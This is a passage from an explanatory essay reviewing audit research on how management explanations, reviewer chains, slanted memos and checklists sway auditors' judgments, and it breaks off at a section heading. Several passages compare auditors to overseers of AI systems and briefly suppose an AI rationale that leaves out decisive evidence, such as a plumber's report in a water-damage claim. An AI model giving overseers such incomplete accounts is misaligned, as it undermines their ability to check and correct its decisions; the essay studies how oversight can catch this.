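*How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* (Mauldin and Wolfe, 2013) reports an experiment in which relying on management's process was clearly wrong. The case involved a company that builds automated production systems under contracts lasting a year or more. Such a company records revenue in proportion to the work done. If P is the contract price, c the cost so far and f the expected future cost, the revenue to date is P × c / (c + f).

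Leaving future costs out of a contract's estimate inflates revenue. Suppose a contract has a price of $10 million, and the company has spent $4 million and will have to spend another $6 million. It has spent 40 percent of the total cost, so it should record 40 percent of the price, or $4 million, as revenue. If the engineers forget $2 million of the future costs, the contract looks 50 percent complete and revenue rises to $5 million. An auditor who checks the $5 million against the engineers' cost reports will find that it agrees, because the reports leave out the same $2 million, and checking 50 more contracts in the same way won't reveal the missing costs.

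In the experiment, 81 senior auditors from one of the four largest audit firms read a case in which the lead engineer had left abruptly and an inexperienced replacement had skipped required steps, which made the cost estimates consistently too low. The case materials stated explicitly that revenue was too high as a result. The researchers asked the auditors whether testing a bigger sample of the engineers' reports would be enough. Five audit partners from different international firms had all confirmed that it would not, but 26 of the 79 auditors who leaned one way or the other (33 percent) judged that it would.

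Some of the auditors had also read that the planned tests of those reports were complete and supported management's revenue figure. This made no significant difference to their first answers, but it made a large difference after everyone read a two-page tutorial. The tutorial explained that noisy evidence calls for a bigger sample, while biased evidence calls for a different source.

| | Had not seen test results | Had seen favorable test results |
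|---|---|---|
| Judged a bigger sample sufficient | 14 of 35 | 12 of 44 |
| Of these, changed their minds after the tutorial | 8 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

After the tutorial, 76 of the 81 auditors correctly answered a question about what kind of evidence a biased process requires. Only five did not, so at least seven of the 12 who did not change their minds had just identified the right principle but failed to apply it. The groups are small, but the pattern is worrying because real auditors often already have favorable results by the time a problem with the process is discovered.

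Auditors who recognized that the reports were biased didn't always choose a good test either. For some auditors, the missing information was the project supervisors' judgment of future production costs, which doesn't appear in outside documents. The partners preferred asking the customer to confirm the whole estimate, but 24 of 38 auditors chose to check subcontractors' documents. Mauldin and Wolfe suggest that the auditors chose the kind of test they perform most often. Inexperience may have contributed, because most of the auditors had worked little with this method of recording revenue.

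### When someone else has answered first

Management's conclusion can influence an auditor who intends to reach an independent one. American rules require management to assess the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts. Management classifies each problem by severity, and the auditor has to make a separate assessment. In *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008) found that knowing management's classification influenced the auditors' own classifications.

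The researchers attribute management's influence on auditors to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring information one has already processed. They designed their experiment to separate this effect from a deliberate decision to use management's view, and concluded that the influence was unintentional. This limits what a reminder to be independent can achieve, because the auditors may already have believed they were independent. The influence shrank when auditors had to evaluate and write down how likely each problem was to affect the accounts and how large the effect could be.

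An audit team can create the same difficulty for itself. Working papers often open with last year's risk ratings already filled in. Majors's *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors Risk Assessment Accuracy* identifies this as a key cause of inaccurate ratings when risks have changed, because auditors tend to leave the old rating in place. They may then test too little and miss a material error if the risk has risen, or waste time on unnecessary testing if it has fallen.

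Even an unrelated conversation may affect how an auditor judges management's explanation. In *The Role of Behavioral Mind-Sets on Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Brown (2013) had 83 experienced auditors argue either for or against scheduling arrangements in a simulated planning meeting, then evaluate management's explanation of a control problem. Those who had argued for the arrangements rated the explanation as more adequate and the problem as less risky. The effect was weaker when the control problem was severe, so a serious problem seems to have made the auditors less agreeable.

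### Confident explanations

A manager's confidence can sway auditors even when the company is high-risk. *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes* (Amble, 2015) describes an experiment in which the accounting researcher Jennifer Joe and her colleagues gave 67 senior auditors a fictional company to audit. The company was either high-risk or low-risk, and its manager introduced his explanations with either "I am absolutely certain" or "I suppose." Auditors were more likely to rely on the confident manager's explanations, but only when the company was high-risk. In that case, they also planned fewer tests and chose less reliable ones.

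Aghazadeh's (2012) doctoral dissertation, *Expressed Confidence and Skepticism*, describes an experiment with nearly the same design. A technology company held inventory that a rival's more advanced product threatened to make obsolete. The controller, who ran the company's accounting, defended the inventory's recorded value by noting that the company's version came in more colors and that it had sold older products in developing countries at reduced prices. When the company was described as risky, its audit committee made only high-level reviews, managers had recently left, and there was strong concern about meeting analysts' forecasts.

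The auditors rated how much testing they would do on a scale from −5 to +5, where zero meant the amount they would expect for a company of that size and industry. At the risky company, their average was 2.93 when the controller sounded hesitant and 1.93 when he sounded certain. When the controller sounded certain, the auditors planned no more extra testing for the risky company than for the safe one (the average across both was 2.00), so his confidence in effect canceled their response to risk. These figures cover the 57 of 68 auditors who correctly identified whether the controller had expressed confidence. The interaction between confidence and risk remained statistically significant when Aghazadeh included all 68.

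When asked how far they would rely on the explanation, the auditors gave similar answers whether or not the controller sounded confident. Most wrote that auditing standards didn't allow them to rely purely on what a client told them. But the testing they planned still varied with the controller's tone, so a firm that surveyed its staff about their skepticism would have learned very little from their answers.

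Joe and Aghazadeh offered different explanations for why confidence swayed auditors only at risky companies, where it deserves less weight. Joe suggested that auditors at a risky company try harder to disregard confidence, and that the effort keeps it in mind, much as jurors struggle to forget evidence a judge has struck from the record. Aghazadeh proposed that the auditors wanted certainty in an uncertain situation, or that the warning signs gave them so much to process that they relied on a shortcut. The dissertation's results don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show whether certainty reassured the auditors or hesitation alarmed them, because no controller gave the explanation in a neutral tone. Alarm would be reasonable, since hesitation from an accountant at a badly run company is a fairly good reason to do more testing.

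### Explanations with figures

Anderson, Kadous and Koonce (2004), in *The role of incentives to manage earnings and quantification in auditors' evaluations*, tested whether putting numbers into an explanation makes it more persuasive. They gave 113 experienced auditors management's innocent explanation for an unexpected change in revenue. They varied whether the explanation included numbers and whether the managers had an incentive to manage earnings, meaning to steer reported profit towards a figure they wanted.

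Only the managers' incentives, not the figures, affected how persuasive the auditors found the explanation. It is reassuring that the auditors weren't swayed by figures alone, and regulators had been urging them to watch for earnings management. But figures also help an auditor judge whether an explanation is sufficient. Suppose revenue is $6 million higher than the auditor expected, and management attributes the difference to a new online store. If the store brought in $2 million, the explanation is true but covers only a third of the difference. Anderson and colleagues found that when earnings management seemed unlikely, auditors failed to use such figures when revising their plans.

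The auditors were judging the speaker instead of the explanation. In an earlier experiment by Haynes, which Aghazadeh reviews, auditors also gave more weight to signs that a source was reliable than to what the evidence showed. An auditor who considers only a manager's motives will accept some mistaken explanations from honest managers and reject some correct ones from managers with a bonus at stake.

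### Excuses and justifications

When auditors find an error, they usually ask management how it happened. A manager who caused it deliberately can offer an excuse, which makes the act seem unintentional ("I forgot to include that invoice"), or a justification, which defends it as appropriate ("The rules let us leave that invoice until January").

Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle (2024), in *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, studied both managers and auditors. In one experiment, managers chose how to explain a deliberate misstatement. They tended to offer excuses when they had left something out rather than actively provided misleading information. In the other, auditors heard the same excuses and became less skeptical, particularly about omissions, so the managers had guessed correctly that auditors would most easily believe an excuse for an omission. A 2020 conference version with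 the same title reports samples of 58 financial reporting managers and 108 professional auditors.

This matters more because dishonest managers may prefer omissions. In another set of experiments, with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors, Hamilton (2020, *Error or Fraud?*) found that managers chose to leave a transaction out of the accounts rather than record it wrongly. Forgetting is a more believable excuse for an omission than for a false number.

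An output that cites a policy, such as the insurer's approval of the water-damage claim, comes with a justification rather than an excuse. The reported results concern auditors' reactions to excuses, so they don't show that people readily accept justifications that cite a rule. There are reasons to expect people to accept such justifications more readily than excuses, and reasons to expect the opposite.

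When a manager says "I forgot," both sides agree that the accounts are wrong. The auditor can have the figure corrected, but may still overlook a fraud and the other errors that may come with it. A justification denies that there is an error, so an auditor who accepts a bad one leaves the wrong figure in place. But a justification also gives the reviewer much more to check. Anyone with the policy and the plumber's report can check whether the damage was sudden, whereas nobody can look up whether a manager really forgot. This helps only if the reviewer reads the rule fairly, which the auditors in Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment did not do when they had a reason to prefer one answer.

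The finding about omissions may apply more directly to AI rationales. An overseer who discovers that a rationale left out the plumber's report could easily assume the omission was an oversight and move on. It would be better to ask what else the system leaves out.

### Wanting to agree

Some auditors hope that management's explanation will hold up. Psychologists call this a directional goal, a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than the most accurate one. One proposed remedy is to require auditors to assess the quality of the client's preferred accounting method, as well as whether the rules permit it. In *The Effect of Quality Assessment and Directional Goal Commitment on Auditor's Acceptance*, Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003) used an experiment to examine how this requirement and auditors' commitment to a directional goal affect acceptance of the client's method.

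Assessing a method's quality means comparing it with its alternatives, which could expose a weak choice that an auditor would otherwise have accepted as permissible. But an auditor who already wants to approve the method can use the same comparison to collect reasons for approving it. The working papers would then contain a longer and more convincing defense of a conclusion the auditor had already reached, and a second reader would have more trouble seeing the problem. The remedy is therefore riskiest with auditors who are strongly committed to the client's side, who are also the ones who most need it.

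Trust may be one source of that commitment. Kerler (2005), in *The Effects of Auditors' Trust in Client Management on Auditors' Judgments*, gave 89 auditors a case describing earlier audits of the same client. Those who read about a satisfying working relationship trusted management more, and auditors with more trust assessed the risk of fraud as lower. In a further study, auditors who trusted management more were more committed to supporting the client's preferred way of recording revenue, and the more committed auditors rated the method more acceptable. The client's financial importance made no difference to either. These links between trust, commitment and acceptance are correlations, so they can't establish that trust caused the approval, but they suggest that an auditor with little to gain financially might still side with a client.

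Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes an experiment in which Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio found a similar effect among 144 German auditors. The auditors had at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions, and the cases contained both outright errors and difficult judgment calls. Auditors proposed smaller corrections to the client's accounts when they felt a greater affinity for the client, and also when the client explicitly asked them to waive changes and tied their future work to a successful merger. But auditors who found the pressure so intense that it threatened their view of themselves as independent professionals proposed larger corrections, so friendliness may work better than pressure for a manager who wants a lenient audit.

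Serving a client well can also make auditors less willing to challenge its management. *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors' Willingness to Challenge Management's Preferred Accounting* (Ricci, 2017) reports an experiment in which auditors who performed better on client service, such as communicating well and being accessible, challenged management less when service was presented as a sign of commitment to the client. Presenting it as progress towards a goal removed the difference, but didn't make the better performers challenge management more than the others did.

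An auditor who has just challenged a client may also be more likely to accept the client's next position. Bucaro and Estep (2022) found that auditors accepted more aggressive accounting after reporting a material weakness, a serious flaw in the company's controls, than after reporting none. They attribute this to licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel freer to relax their standards afterwards. In a second experiment, prompting auditors to think about audit quality reduced the effect. The result complicates evaluating reviewers by how often they object, because an objection may make the next acceptance more likely.

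### When is acceptance a mistake?

Accepting management's explanation can be reasonable. Management knows the business far better than the auditor does, and most of its answers to routine questions are presumably true. Suppose that 95 of 100 explanations are sound and that testing each one independently takes ten hours. Auditors would need 1,000 hours to test them all and find the five bad ones. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) explains that reasonable assurance accepts some risk of material misstatement for practical reasons. It can also be sensible to rely more on management when it is more competent, as auditors did in an experiment by Hirst, also in Aghazadeh's review.

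Experiments that measure only a shift in judgment may not show that auditors judged badly. Aghazadeh says the task of valuing the technology company's stock had no objective answer. If confident controllers are usually better informed, the auditors who tested less may have been right to do so. The same doubt applies to much of the research on incentives, trust and management's classifications of control problems. Koch and Salterio's cases included outright errors, but where the issue was a judgment call, a smaller correction is not necessarily a worse one.

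The case for accepting management's explanations is much weaker where researchers had a standard for the right answer. In the experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, managers were excusing deliberate misstatements, so auditors who softened were moving away from the truth, even if they couldn't have known it. Majors studied risks that had changed, which made last year's rating inaccurate. The clearest case is Mauldin and Wolfe's, because testing more of the engineers' reports could not reveal costs that the reports left out. Relying on management's process saves time only when that process can reveal the error, and a third of the auditors chose to rely on it after reading that it could not.

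An experiment can also show that auditors made a mistake without establishing the right answer, if something irrelevant to the question influenced them. The scheduling discussion in Brown's experiment contained no information about the client's controls. Yet auditors who had argued for the arrangements then judged the same explanation differently from those who had argued against them, so at least one group was further from the truth than it needed to be.

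## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

A second reviewer can catch errors visible in a document, such as a sum that doesn't add up or an openly one-sided argument, but is much less likely to catch what it leaves out. Audit firms depend on such reviewers. If management has persuaded an auditor that the battery patent is worth $40 million, a manager and then a partner still have to approve the working papers. They usually read the papers without redoing the work, so they see a colleague's written case for a conclusion, much as an AI overseer sees a system's rationale.

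### The chain of review

Kent, Arnold and Schmee describe the traditional review sequence. A junior auditor performs a test, records the evidence in the working papers, reaches a conclusion and passes the papers to a senior auditor. Once the senior approves them, the senior sends them to the manager. The partner, who is responsible for the opinion, reads last and focuses on the most important judgments.

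For some audits, the firm also appoints an engagement quality reviewer to assess the team's main judgments. Under *SQMS 2*, a standard from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, this review can be less extensive when the audit involves fewer significant judgments. *How to prevent late-stage engagement quality review surprises* (*Journal of Accountancy*, 2026) explains that the reviewer must approve the work before the firm issues its report. The article recommends involving the reviewer earlier, because a problem found at the end leaves the team little time to fix it and can damage the relationship with the client.

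### Review as persuasion

In 1997 the accounting researchers Rich, Solomon and Trotman described audit review as persuasion. The preparer wants the reviewer to accept the work with few questions, and the reviewer's opinion affects the preparer's career, so the preparer has good reason to write convincingly. Reviewers know this because they were once preparers. They look for signs of slanting, which researchers call stylization, and rely less on workpapers that show them.

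Reviewers who discount slanted papers accurately should prevent much of the harm, but they can't recover the evidence those papers leave out. Suppose a junior auditor examines ten pieces of evidence on whether a customer will pay a large debt, then writes a memo describing five reassuring ones. The other five might be just as reassuring, or they might all be alarming. A reviewer who suspects slanting can trust the memo less, but can't tell from the memo which is true.

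Preparers may also believe their own slanted accounts. Duh, Lin and Liao (2016), in *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance*, summarize earlier research on how preparers respond to reviewers. Tan and Shankar found that preparers got better performance ratings when their papers agreed with the reviewer's opinion. Wilks found that auditors who knew their reviewer's view distorted the evidence towards it before making a decision. The distortion affected how these auditors reached their conclusion, not just how they presented it, so a reviewer who checks such a file for signs of deliberate persuasion may not find any.

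### How a conclusion affects the file

Memory can also bias an audit file. *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (Ricchiute, 1998) reports two experiments in which auditors judged whether there was substantial doubt that a client could stay in business. As in a firm, a senior auditor made an initial decision and then documented the evidence, and a partner made the final decision from that documentation.

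The seniors' decisions biased which evidence they later recognized. A senior who had already decided that the company would survive could leave out a warning sign without meaning to hide it. The order in which seniors arranged the evidence also affected the partners' decisions. For example, a file might explain that the company lost its largest customer, so it couldn't pay its suppliers, which led its bank to withdraw a loan. The same three facts may look less serious if the senior files them separately under sales, suppliers and borrowing.

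*The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation and on partners' decisions* (Ricchiute, 1999) later examined what seniors write down rather than what they recognize. The distinction matters for the persuasion account because even a senior whom the partner has asked to be candid can't supply evidence the senior no longer remembers. Having the senior record the evidence before deciding would help, though a senior who forms an early opinion could still be selective about what to record.

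The amount of justification in a file can also mislead a reviewer. Koonce, Anderson and Marchant (1995) found in *Justification of Decisions in Auditing* that auditors write more justifications when they expect a review. They also found that auditors wrote more in their planning memos when the evidence was inconsistent than when it supported the explanation. Doubtful points need more discussion, so a long list of reasons may be a sign of a weak case and shouldn't reassure a reviewer.

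### Do reviewers see through a slanted memo?

The most direct support for the persuasion account comes from an experiment in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented in Audit Workpapers?* (Tan and Yip-Ow, 2001). Auditors reviewed a preparer's work on an unpaid debt owed by a client's major customer. The preparer had concluded either that the client could collect the money or that it couldn't. Some reviewers read a neutral memo, while others read one that emphasized the evidence for the preparer's conclusion and played down the evidence against it. Reviewers relied less on the preparer's conclusion when the memo was slanted.

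It is encouraging that reviewers notice slanting and rely less on the conclusion, but this doesn't establish whether the conclusion is wrong. A reviewer who discounts every slanted memo will also discount correct conclusions that a preparer has argued too eagerly. The preparer in this experiment was also heavy-handed, and reviewers who react to a lopsided memo may still miss a single omission from a balanced one.

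Later work by Tan and Trotman (2003), *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, found a more mixed pattern. Reviewers' success at detecting wrong conclusions and faulty documentation depended on which kind of error the preparer had emphasized, on the reviewer's rank and on how sensitive the reviewer was to slanting. Reviewers' expectations helped them in some conditions and hindered them in others. For instance, a reviewer who expects preparers to polish their conclusions might examine the conclusion closely and skim the supporting documents.

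Reviewers can also fail to discount a bias they can plainly see. Bloomberg BNA reported on an experiment in which 119 managers and senior managers from two of the four largest audit firms, with nine years' experience on average, reviewed a senior auditor's judgments about inventory. All of them read that the client's staff were competent and the risk was low. The researchers varied whether the senior had found the client's controller "extremely pleasant" or "extremely unpleasant, arrogant and condescending." The senior's feelings influenced the reviewers, whose recommendations could differ widely as a result, even though they had never met the controller and a controller's manners have very little bearing on whether old stock will sell. The first auditor can therefore pass management's influence on to the reviewer.

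### Writing down both sides

An obvious response to slanted memos is to require preparers to record the evidence on both sides. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers*, tested this with a case based on a real company that had experienced fraud. Auditors assessed its control environment, meaning the management attitudes, oversight and procedures that make fraud harder to commit. They justified their assessments in one of three ways:

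- A supporting memo gives the evidence for the auditor's conclusion.
- A balanced memo gives the evidence for and against it.
- A component memo takes the parts of the task one at a time and gives the important positive and negative evidence on each.

Auditors who wrote a component memo thought the company's controls were more likely to prevent fraud than the other two groups did, even though that memo seems the most thorough. The form of the memo also affected the auditors who reviewed the work.

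Agoglia and his co-authors traced the result to the mix of evidence. Companies can have more good features than bad ones even while someone is committing fraud, so an auditor who lists what is important in every component ends up looking mostly at good features. If a company has 16 strengths and four weaknesses, a component memo might list a dozen of the strengths next to the four weaknesses. The memo would read like a description of a well-run company, even if one of the weaknesses is that the chief executive can override any control. A code of conduct and a good training program won't stop a chief executive who can ignore them.

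This is a problem for the persuasion account, because a component memo can report both sides fairly, which gives a reviewer on guard against salesmanship no reason to discount it. The reviewer needs to ask whether any one weakness is serious enough to outweigh the rest, and that takes knowledge of how frauds happen. *Reviewing the literature on audit teams* (Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio, 2026) reports that later work by Agoglia and others suggested that reviewers with experience of the specific task can reduce the memo's effect.

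The experiment doesn't show that supporting memos are better in general, because it used only one case, with mostly positive evidence. With mostly negative evidence, a component memo might make auditors too pessimistic instead.

### Face to face or on screen

Part of a review's benefit comes before the reviewer reads anything, because preparers who expect questions do better work. The effect depends on how they expect to be questioned. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) compared auditors who expected a face-to-face review, an electronic review or no review. Those who expected a face-to-face review made better judgments, felt more accountable and were less influenced by the previous year's working papers, but they worked less efficiently. Those who expected an electronic review generally did no better than those who expected no review.

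Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2007), in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, matched preparers with reviewers to test whether reviewers make up for weaker workpapers under electronic review by reading more critically. Documentation was generally worse under electronic review, and the reviewers neither recognized this nor compensated for it. Their own judgments were worse too. Together with the unpaid-debt experiment, this suggests that reviewers notice what a preparer has emphasized more easily than what the preparer has left out.

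One drawback of face-to-face review is that preparers may slant their search for evidence toward what they know the reviewer wants to hear. Duh and colleagues gave 78 auditors a client's explanation for a change in the amount its customers owed. Some auditors had a supervisor who tended to trust such explanations, and others had a skeptical one. Auditors with a skeptical supervisor thought the explanation was less likely to account for the change, whether they expected to discuss their work in person or by email. When they expected to meet in person, they also searched for more evidence against the explanation and less evidence for it than auditors with a trusting supervisor did. This difference was smaller when auditors expected an email review.

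Review therefore adds less when auditors know what their supervisor prefers, whichever way the preference leans. The trusting supervisor receives a file that favors the client and may take it as independent confirmation. The skeptical supervisor's file is probably safer for investors, but it also reflects the supervisor's own opinion. Email made the search for evidence less one-sided but did not make the judgments more independent, so it is at best a partial remedy.

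Most of this research predates routine video calls and shared online files. Cameran and colleagues suggest that familiarity with newer technology may remove some of the advantages of meeting in person. But a preparer who expects someone to ask how they know a claim is true probably still has a reason to find out.

### Rank, familiarity and workload

Reviewers of different ranks tend to find different errors. In an experiment that Cameran and colleagues review, Harding and Trotman found that senior auditors were better at identifying conceptual errors and staff auditors were better at identifying mechanical ones. A conceptual error is a mistake in reasoning, such as assuming that the coating will sell for eight years because the patent lasts that long. A mechanical error is a slip in carrying out the work, such as discounting the patent's cash flows with the wrong formula. If the errors are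 in the arithmetic, a partner who reads after a manager may therefore add less than a junior colleague who rechecks the calculations.

Messier and colleagues found that partners were significantly overconfident about their ability to detect errors. The danger is that the people below the partner rely on the partner to catch what they miss, while the partner assumes they have already checked the details. As Cameran and colleagues point out, software is likely to remove many mechanical errors, so a larger share of the errors left for reviewers would be conceptual.

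It is less clear whether reviewers should know who prepared the work. Tan and Jamal found that managers rated memos by outstanding seniors more favorably when they knew who had written them. Favere-Marchesi found that familiarity with preparers improved the audit team's performance in reviews that included face-to-face discussion. The studies measured different things, though Cameran and colleagues treat their findings as contradictory. A manager can be too generous to a trusted colleague's memo and still know which questions to ask that colleague in person. Familiarity becomes a more serious problem when the reviewer has helped shape the conclusion. Peecher and colleagues found that supervisors who wanted the client's preferred answer increased the risk of biased judgments when they actively coached subordinates.

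Reviewers also have to fit reviews around other work. Duh and colleagues describe a study in which reviewers considered face-to-face review more effective and electronic review more convenient. When the risk of misstatement was low, a heavy workload made them more likely to choose electronic review. When the risk was high, they preferred to meet the preparer however busy they were. This is a reasonable way to ration time if the risk rating is right. But if management's explanation has already persuaded the team that the risk is low, a busy reviewer may do only a quick electronic review of the file that most needs a difficult conversation with the preparer.

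### Two readers of the same file

Adding readers has limited value, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a batch of files contains 100 errors, 60 of which can be found from the papers alone. The other 40 can be found only by checking evidence outside the papers. A reader who finds 70 percent of the visible errors catches 42. A second reader with the same success rate catches about 13 of the remaining 18, for a total of 55. In practice, the second reader would probably catch fewer than 13, because errors that survive one reading tend to be harder to spot. However many readers the firm adds, they can't find more than 60 errors from the papers alone.

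Now suppose the second reviewer goes back to the underlying evidence and finds half of the 58 errors that the first reader missed, including half of those that don't show in the papers. That brings the total caught to 71. This reviewer is less thorough than the second reader but catches more than twice as many additional errors. These checks take time, so a firm would have to reserve them for the files where a mistake would do the most harm.

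None of the experiments above varied whether reviewers opened the underlying evidence, so they don't show how large this gain would be in practice. The gain also depends on which evidence the reviewer opens, since going back to the engineers' cost reports in Mauldin and Wolfe's case would have revealed nothing.

Handling evidence directly can also distort a reviewer's judgment. Rau and Moser (1999), in *Does performing other audit tasks affect going-concern judgments?*, found that when supervising seniors performed some of the audit tasks themselves, the evidence from those tasks had more influence on their later judgment of whether the client could stay in business. A reviewer who personally checks the one reassuring contract in a file may give it too much weight. Looking for evidence that could overturn the conclusion is safer. In the water-damage claim, a second overseer who asks for any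 record of how long the pipe had been leaking will find the plumber's report, while one who rereads the rationale will find only the same correct clause and date of discovery.

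## Do checklists make reviewers less critical?

A checklist can make reviewers less critical, particularly when it doesn't address the question they have to decide. Audit firms use checklists to keep people from forgetting things, and this often works. Checklists work less well when the auditor has to weigh the items against one another, or when a page of ticks makes a doubtful claim feel settled.

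### What a completed checklist shows

Auditors use a disclosure checklist to record whether the accounts include each item the rules require, and a red-flag checklist to record warning signs of fraud, such as one family controlling the board.

Suppose the auditor of the battery patent completes a disclosure checklist. The accounts state the coating's useful life and the discount rate, so the auditor ticks both items. The auditor would also tick both if the accounts gave the coating a useful life of 30 years. The completed list shows that readers can find the figures, not that the figures are reasonable. Disclosure still protects readers by letting them judge the figures, which matters given how much Lehman's filings left out.

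A completed red-flag checklist bears more directly on fraud, but it shows only which warning signs the auditor noticed. Many honest companies would get three ticks for fast growth, heavy debt and a new finance director. A company with no ticks might be honest, or its managers might hide things well.

The insurer's overseer could have the same trouble with a form for checking whether a rationale cites a clause, gives a date and addresses intent, because the water-damage rationale would pass all three checks.

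### A disclosure checklist and two aggressive treatments

Some businesses told the European Commission in 2010 that auditors were focusing on checklists to satisfy inspectors, at the expense of professional judgment. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) tested a version of this complaint on 55 auditors from two Dutch offices of one of the four largest audit firms. The auditors judged two accounting treatments at a fictional company. About half completed a disclosure checklist before each judgment, and the others did not. The researchers also varied whether the company's management or an independent audit committee had hired the auditor.

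In the first case, the company had bought a ten-year patent that its accounts now valued at €12 million. Sales had dropped, so management had to test whether the patent was still worth that much. Selling it would bring in €11 million after costs, while continuing to use it was worth €9 million. Management chose the lower figure because supply contracts made it unwilling to sell, so it recorded a loss of €3 million instead of €1 million. The managers had already missed their bonus for the year, and the larger loss would make later profits look better by cutting the yearly charge for the patent from about €1.8 million to €1.5 million over its remaining six years.

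The second case went the other way. The company was struggling to meet the conditions of a bank loan and was three years into a six-year contract to build a terminal. For two years it had recorded no profit on the contract because it couldn't reliably estimate the outcome. In the third year, management decided that it could. It expected revenue of €125 million and costs of €100 million. It had spent €45 million, so it treated the contract as 45 percent complete, which produced a profit of €11.25 million for the year. But costs had overrun in both earlier years, and management hadn't changed its €100 million estimate.

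The researchers designed both treatments to be aggressive without explicitly breaking a rule. The patent treatment is a doubtful example, because IAS 36, the international standard on write-downs, requires companies to use the higher of the two values. However, the researchers told the auditors in the instructions that the cases were ambiguous and had no single correct answer.

The checklists were based on one that auditors use in practice. The patent list had 14 items, including whether the accounts gave the discount rate, and the construction list had 11, including whether they explained how the company measured its progress. The accounts disclosed every item that applied, so the lists gave the auditors no information about whether the accounting was acceptable.

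Even so, auditors who had completed the lists rated the patent treatment 6.22 and the construction treatment 5.78 on an eleven-point scale from 0 (fully unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable). Auditors without the lists gave both treatments an average of 4.21, according to the paper's text, though its table puts the patent average at 4.25. The lists therefore moved the typical auditor from mild disapproval to mild approval. The averages for each group show where most of that movement came from:

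| Who hired the auditor | Patent, no list | Patent, with list | Construction, no list | Construction, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 3.77 | 6.93 | 3.69 | 6.57 |
| Audit committee | 4.67 | 5.46 | 4.67 | 4.92 |

The list raised ratings by about three points among auditors hired by management, but by less than one point among those hired by the audit committee. Without the list, the auditors management had hired were, if anything, slightly stricter than the others.

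Van Rinsum and his co-authors offer two explanations. One is automation bias, in which people rely on a tool and stop looking for problems it doesn't point out. The other is that people prefer conclusions that will please whoever they answer to, and a satisfactory checklist gives them a respectable reason to reach one.

The auditors' checklist answers give some reason to doubt that a clean list was what reassured them. On average, they marked about two of the 14 patent items and three of the 11 construction items as missing, even though the accounts contained everything relevant. Auditors who marked more items as missing were no stricter in their ratings. Filling in the form may therefore have mattered more than the result, although a modest link could easily go undetected with only 27 checklist users. When asked afterwards how critically they had looked at the accounting, the groups gave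 similar answers, so the auditors don't seem to have noticed a change.

The published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2018), makes a narrower claim than the working paper. The working paper's first conclusion was that disclosure checklists make auditors more lenient in general. The published abstract focuses on auditors who feel accountable to management and proposes that a checklist puts them in "a less critical state of mind," which makes them more likely to favor the client. The narrower claim fits the results better, because the checklists had little effect on auditors working for the audit committee.

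The study had only 13 to 15 auditors in each group, all from one firm in one region. Nearly half were staff auditors or more junior, who wouldn't normally make the final decision on such questions. The groups without a checklist had no other form to complete, so any routine paperwork might have had the same effect. And because the accounts in both cases disclosed everything relevant, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a checklist exposes a real gap, as it is meant to.

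### Red flags and fraud

In the best-known early test of a red-flag checklist, auditors who completed one rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors who worked without one when the case contained fraud. When the case contained no fraud, the checklist made no significant difference. Pincus published the experiment in 1989, and *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* (Wood, 2012) describes it.

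Hayes (2006), in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision*, notes that auditors who used Pincus's questionnaire did gather warning signs more completely and consistently. They seem to have gone wrong when they turned those signs into a judgment. Pincus suggested that auditors without the questionnaire may have focused on the bad signs, while questionnaire users considered a more balanced mix of good, bad and neutral ones. In the component memos discussed in the last section, a company's many ordinary strengths similarly crowded out a few serious weaknesses.

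According to van Rinsum and colleagues, Asare and Wright (2004) also found that auditors with a standard risk checklist were less effective at identifying fraud. A checklist presents warning signs one at a time, but they may reveal a fraud only when considered together. For example, a bonus tied to sales, a weak audit committee and a jump in revenue on the last day of the year are each fairly common. Together they suggest that someone had a reason to inflate sales, a chance to do it and perhaps the willingness.

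Tseng and Chang (2006), in *Effects Of A Decision Aid For The Assessment Of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, suggest that Pincus's list users did worse because the list gave them no help in weighting and combining the signs. A statistical model can provide that help. In a logistic regression, the probability of fraud is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where each x is 1 if a warning sign is present and 0 if it is absent, each b is the weight that past cases give to that sign, and b₀ sets the starting level. Suppose b₀ is −4. Two strong signs with weights of 2 and 1.5 give a probability of about 38 percent, while two weak signs with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 give about 3 percent. Both companies would have two ticks on a checklist.

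Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared auditors who had a checklist, a logistic model that suggested a risk assessment, an expert system, or no aid. The expert system, software that applies specialists' rules to a case, took auditors through a dialogue. Auditors with the checklist distinguished between levels of fraud risk no better than those with no aid. Those with the model did better, and those with the expert system did best. Auditors with the expert system also chose more consistent audit responses than those with the model.

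The researchers credit the dialogue, which they believe made auditors more willing to rely on the system's assessment. That is plausible, but the expert system also differed from the checklist in other ways, such as combining the warning signs, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the dialogue.

Tseng and Chang found that a logistic model also outperformed practicing auditors on 45 audits with fraud and 206 without, all from large Taiwanese firms. This result probably overstates the model's performance. Some cases were up to ten years old, and the managers who reported the warning signs could already have known which audits involved fraud. Managers who knew that a client was dishonest may have remembered a domineering chief executive more clearly than an auditor would have seen one at the time. Fraud was also far more common in the sample than in ordinary audits, so a model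 that works well on the sample could produce many false alarms in practice.

### How irrelevant facts dilute a warning

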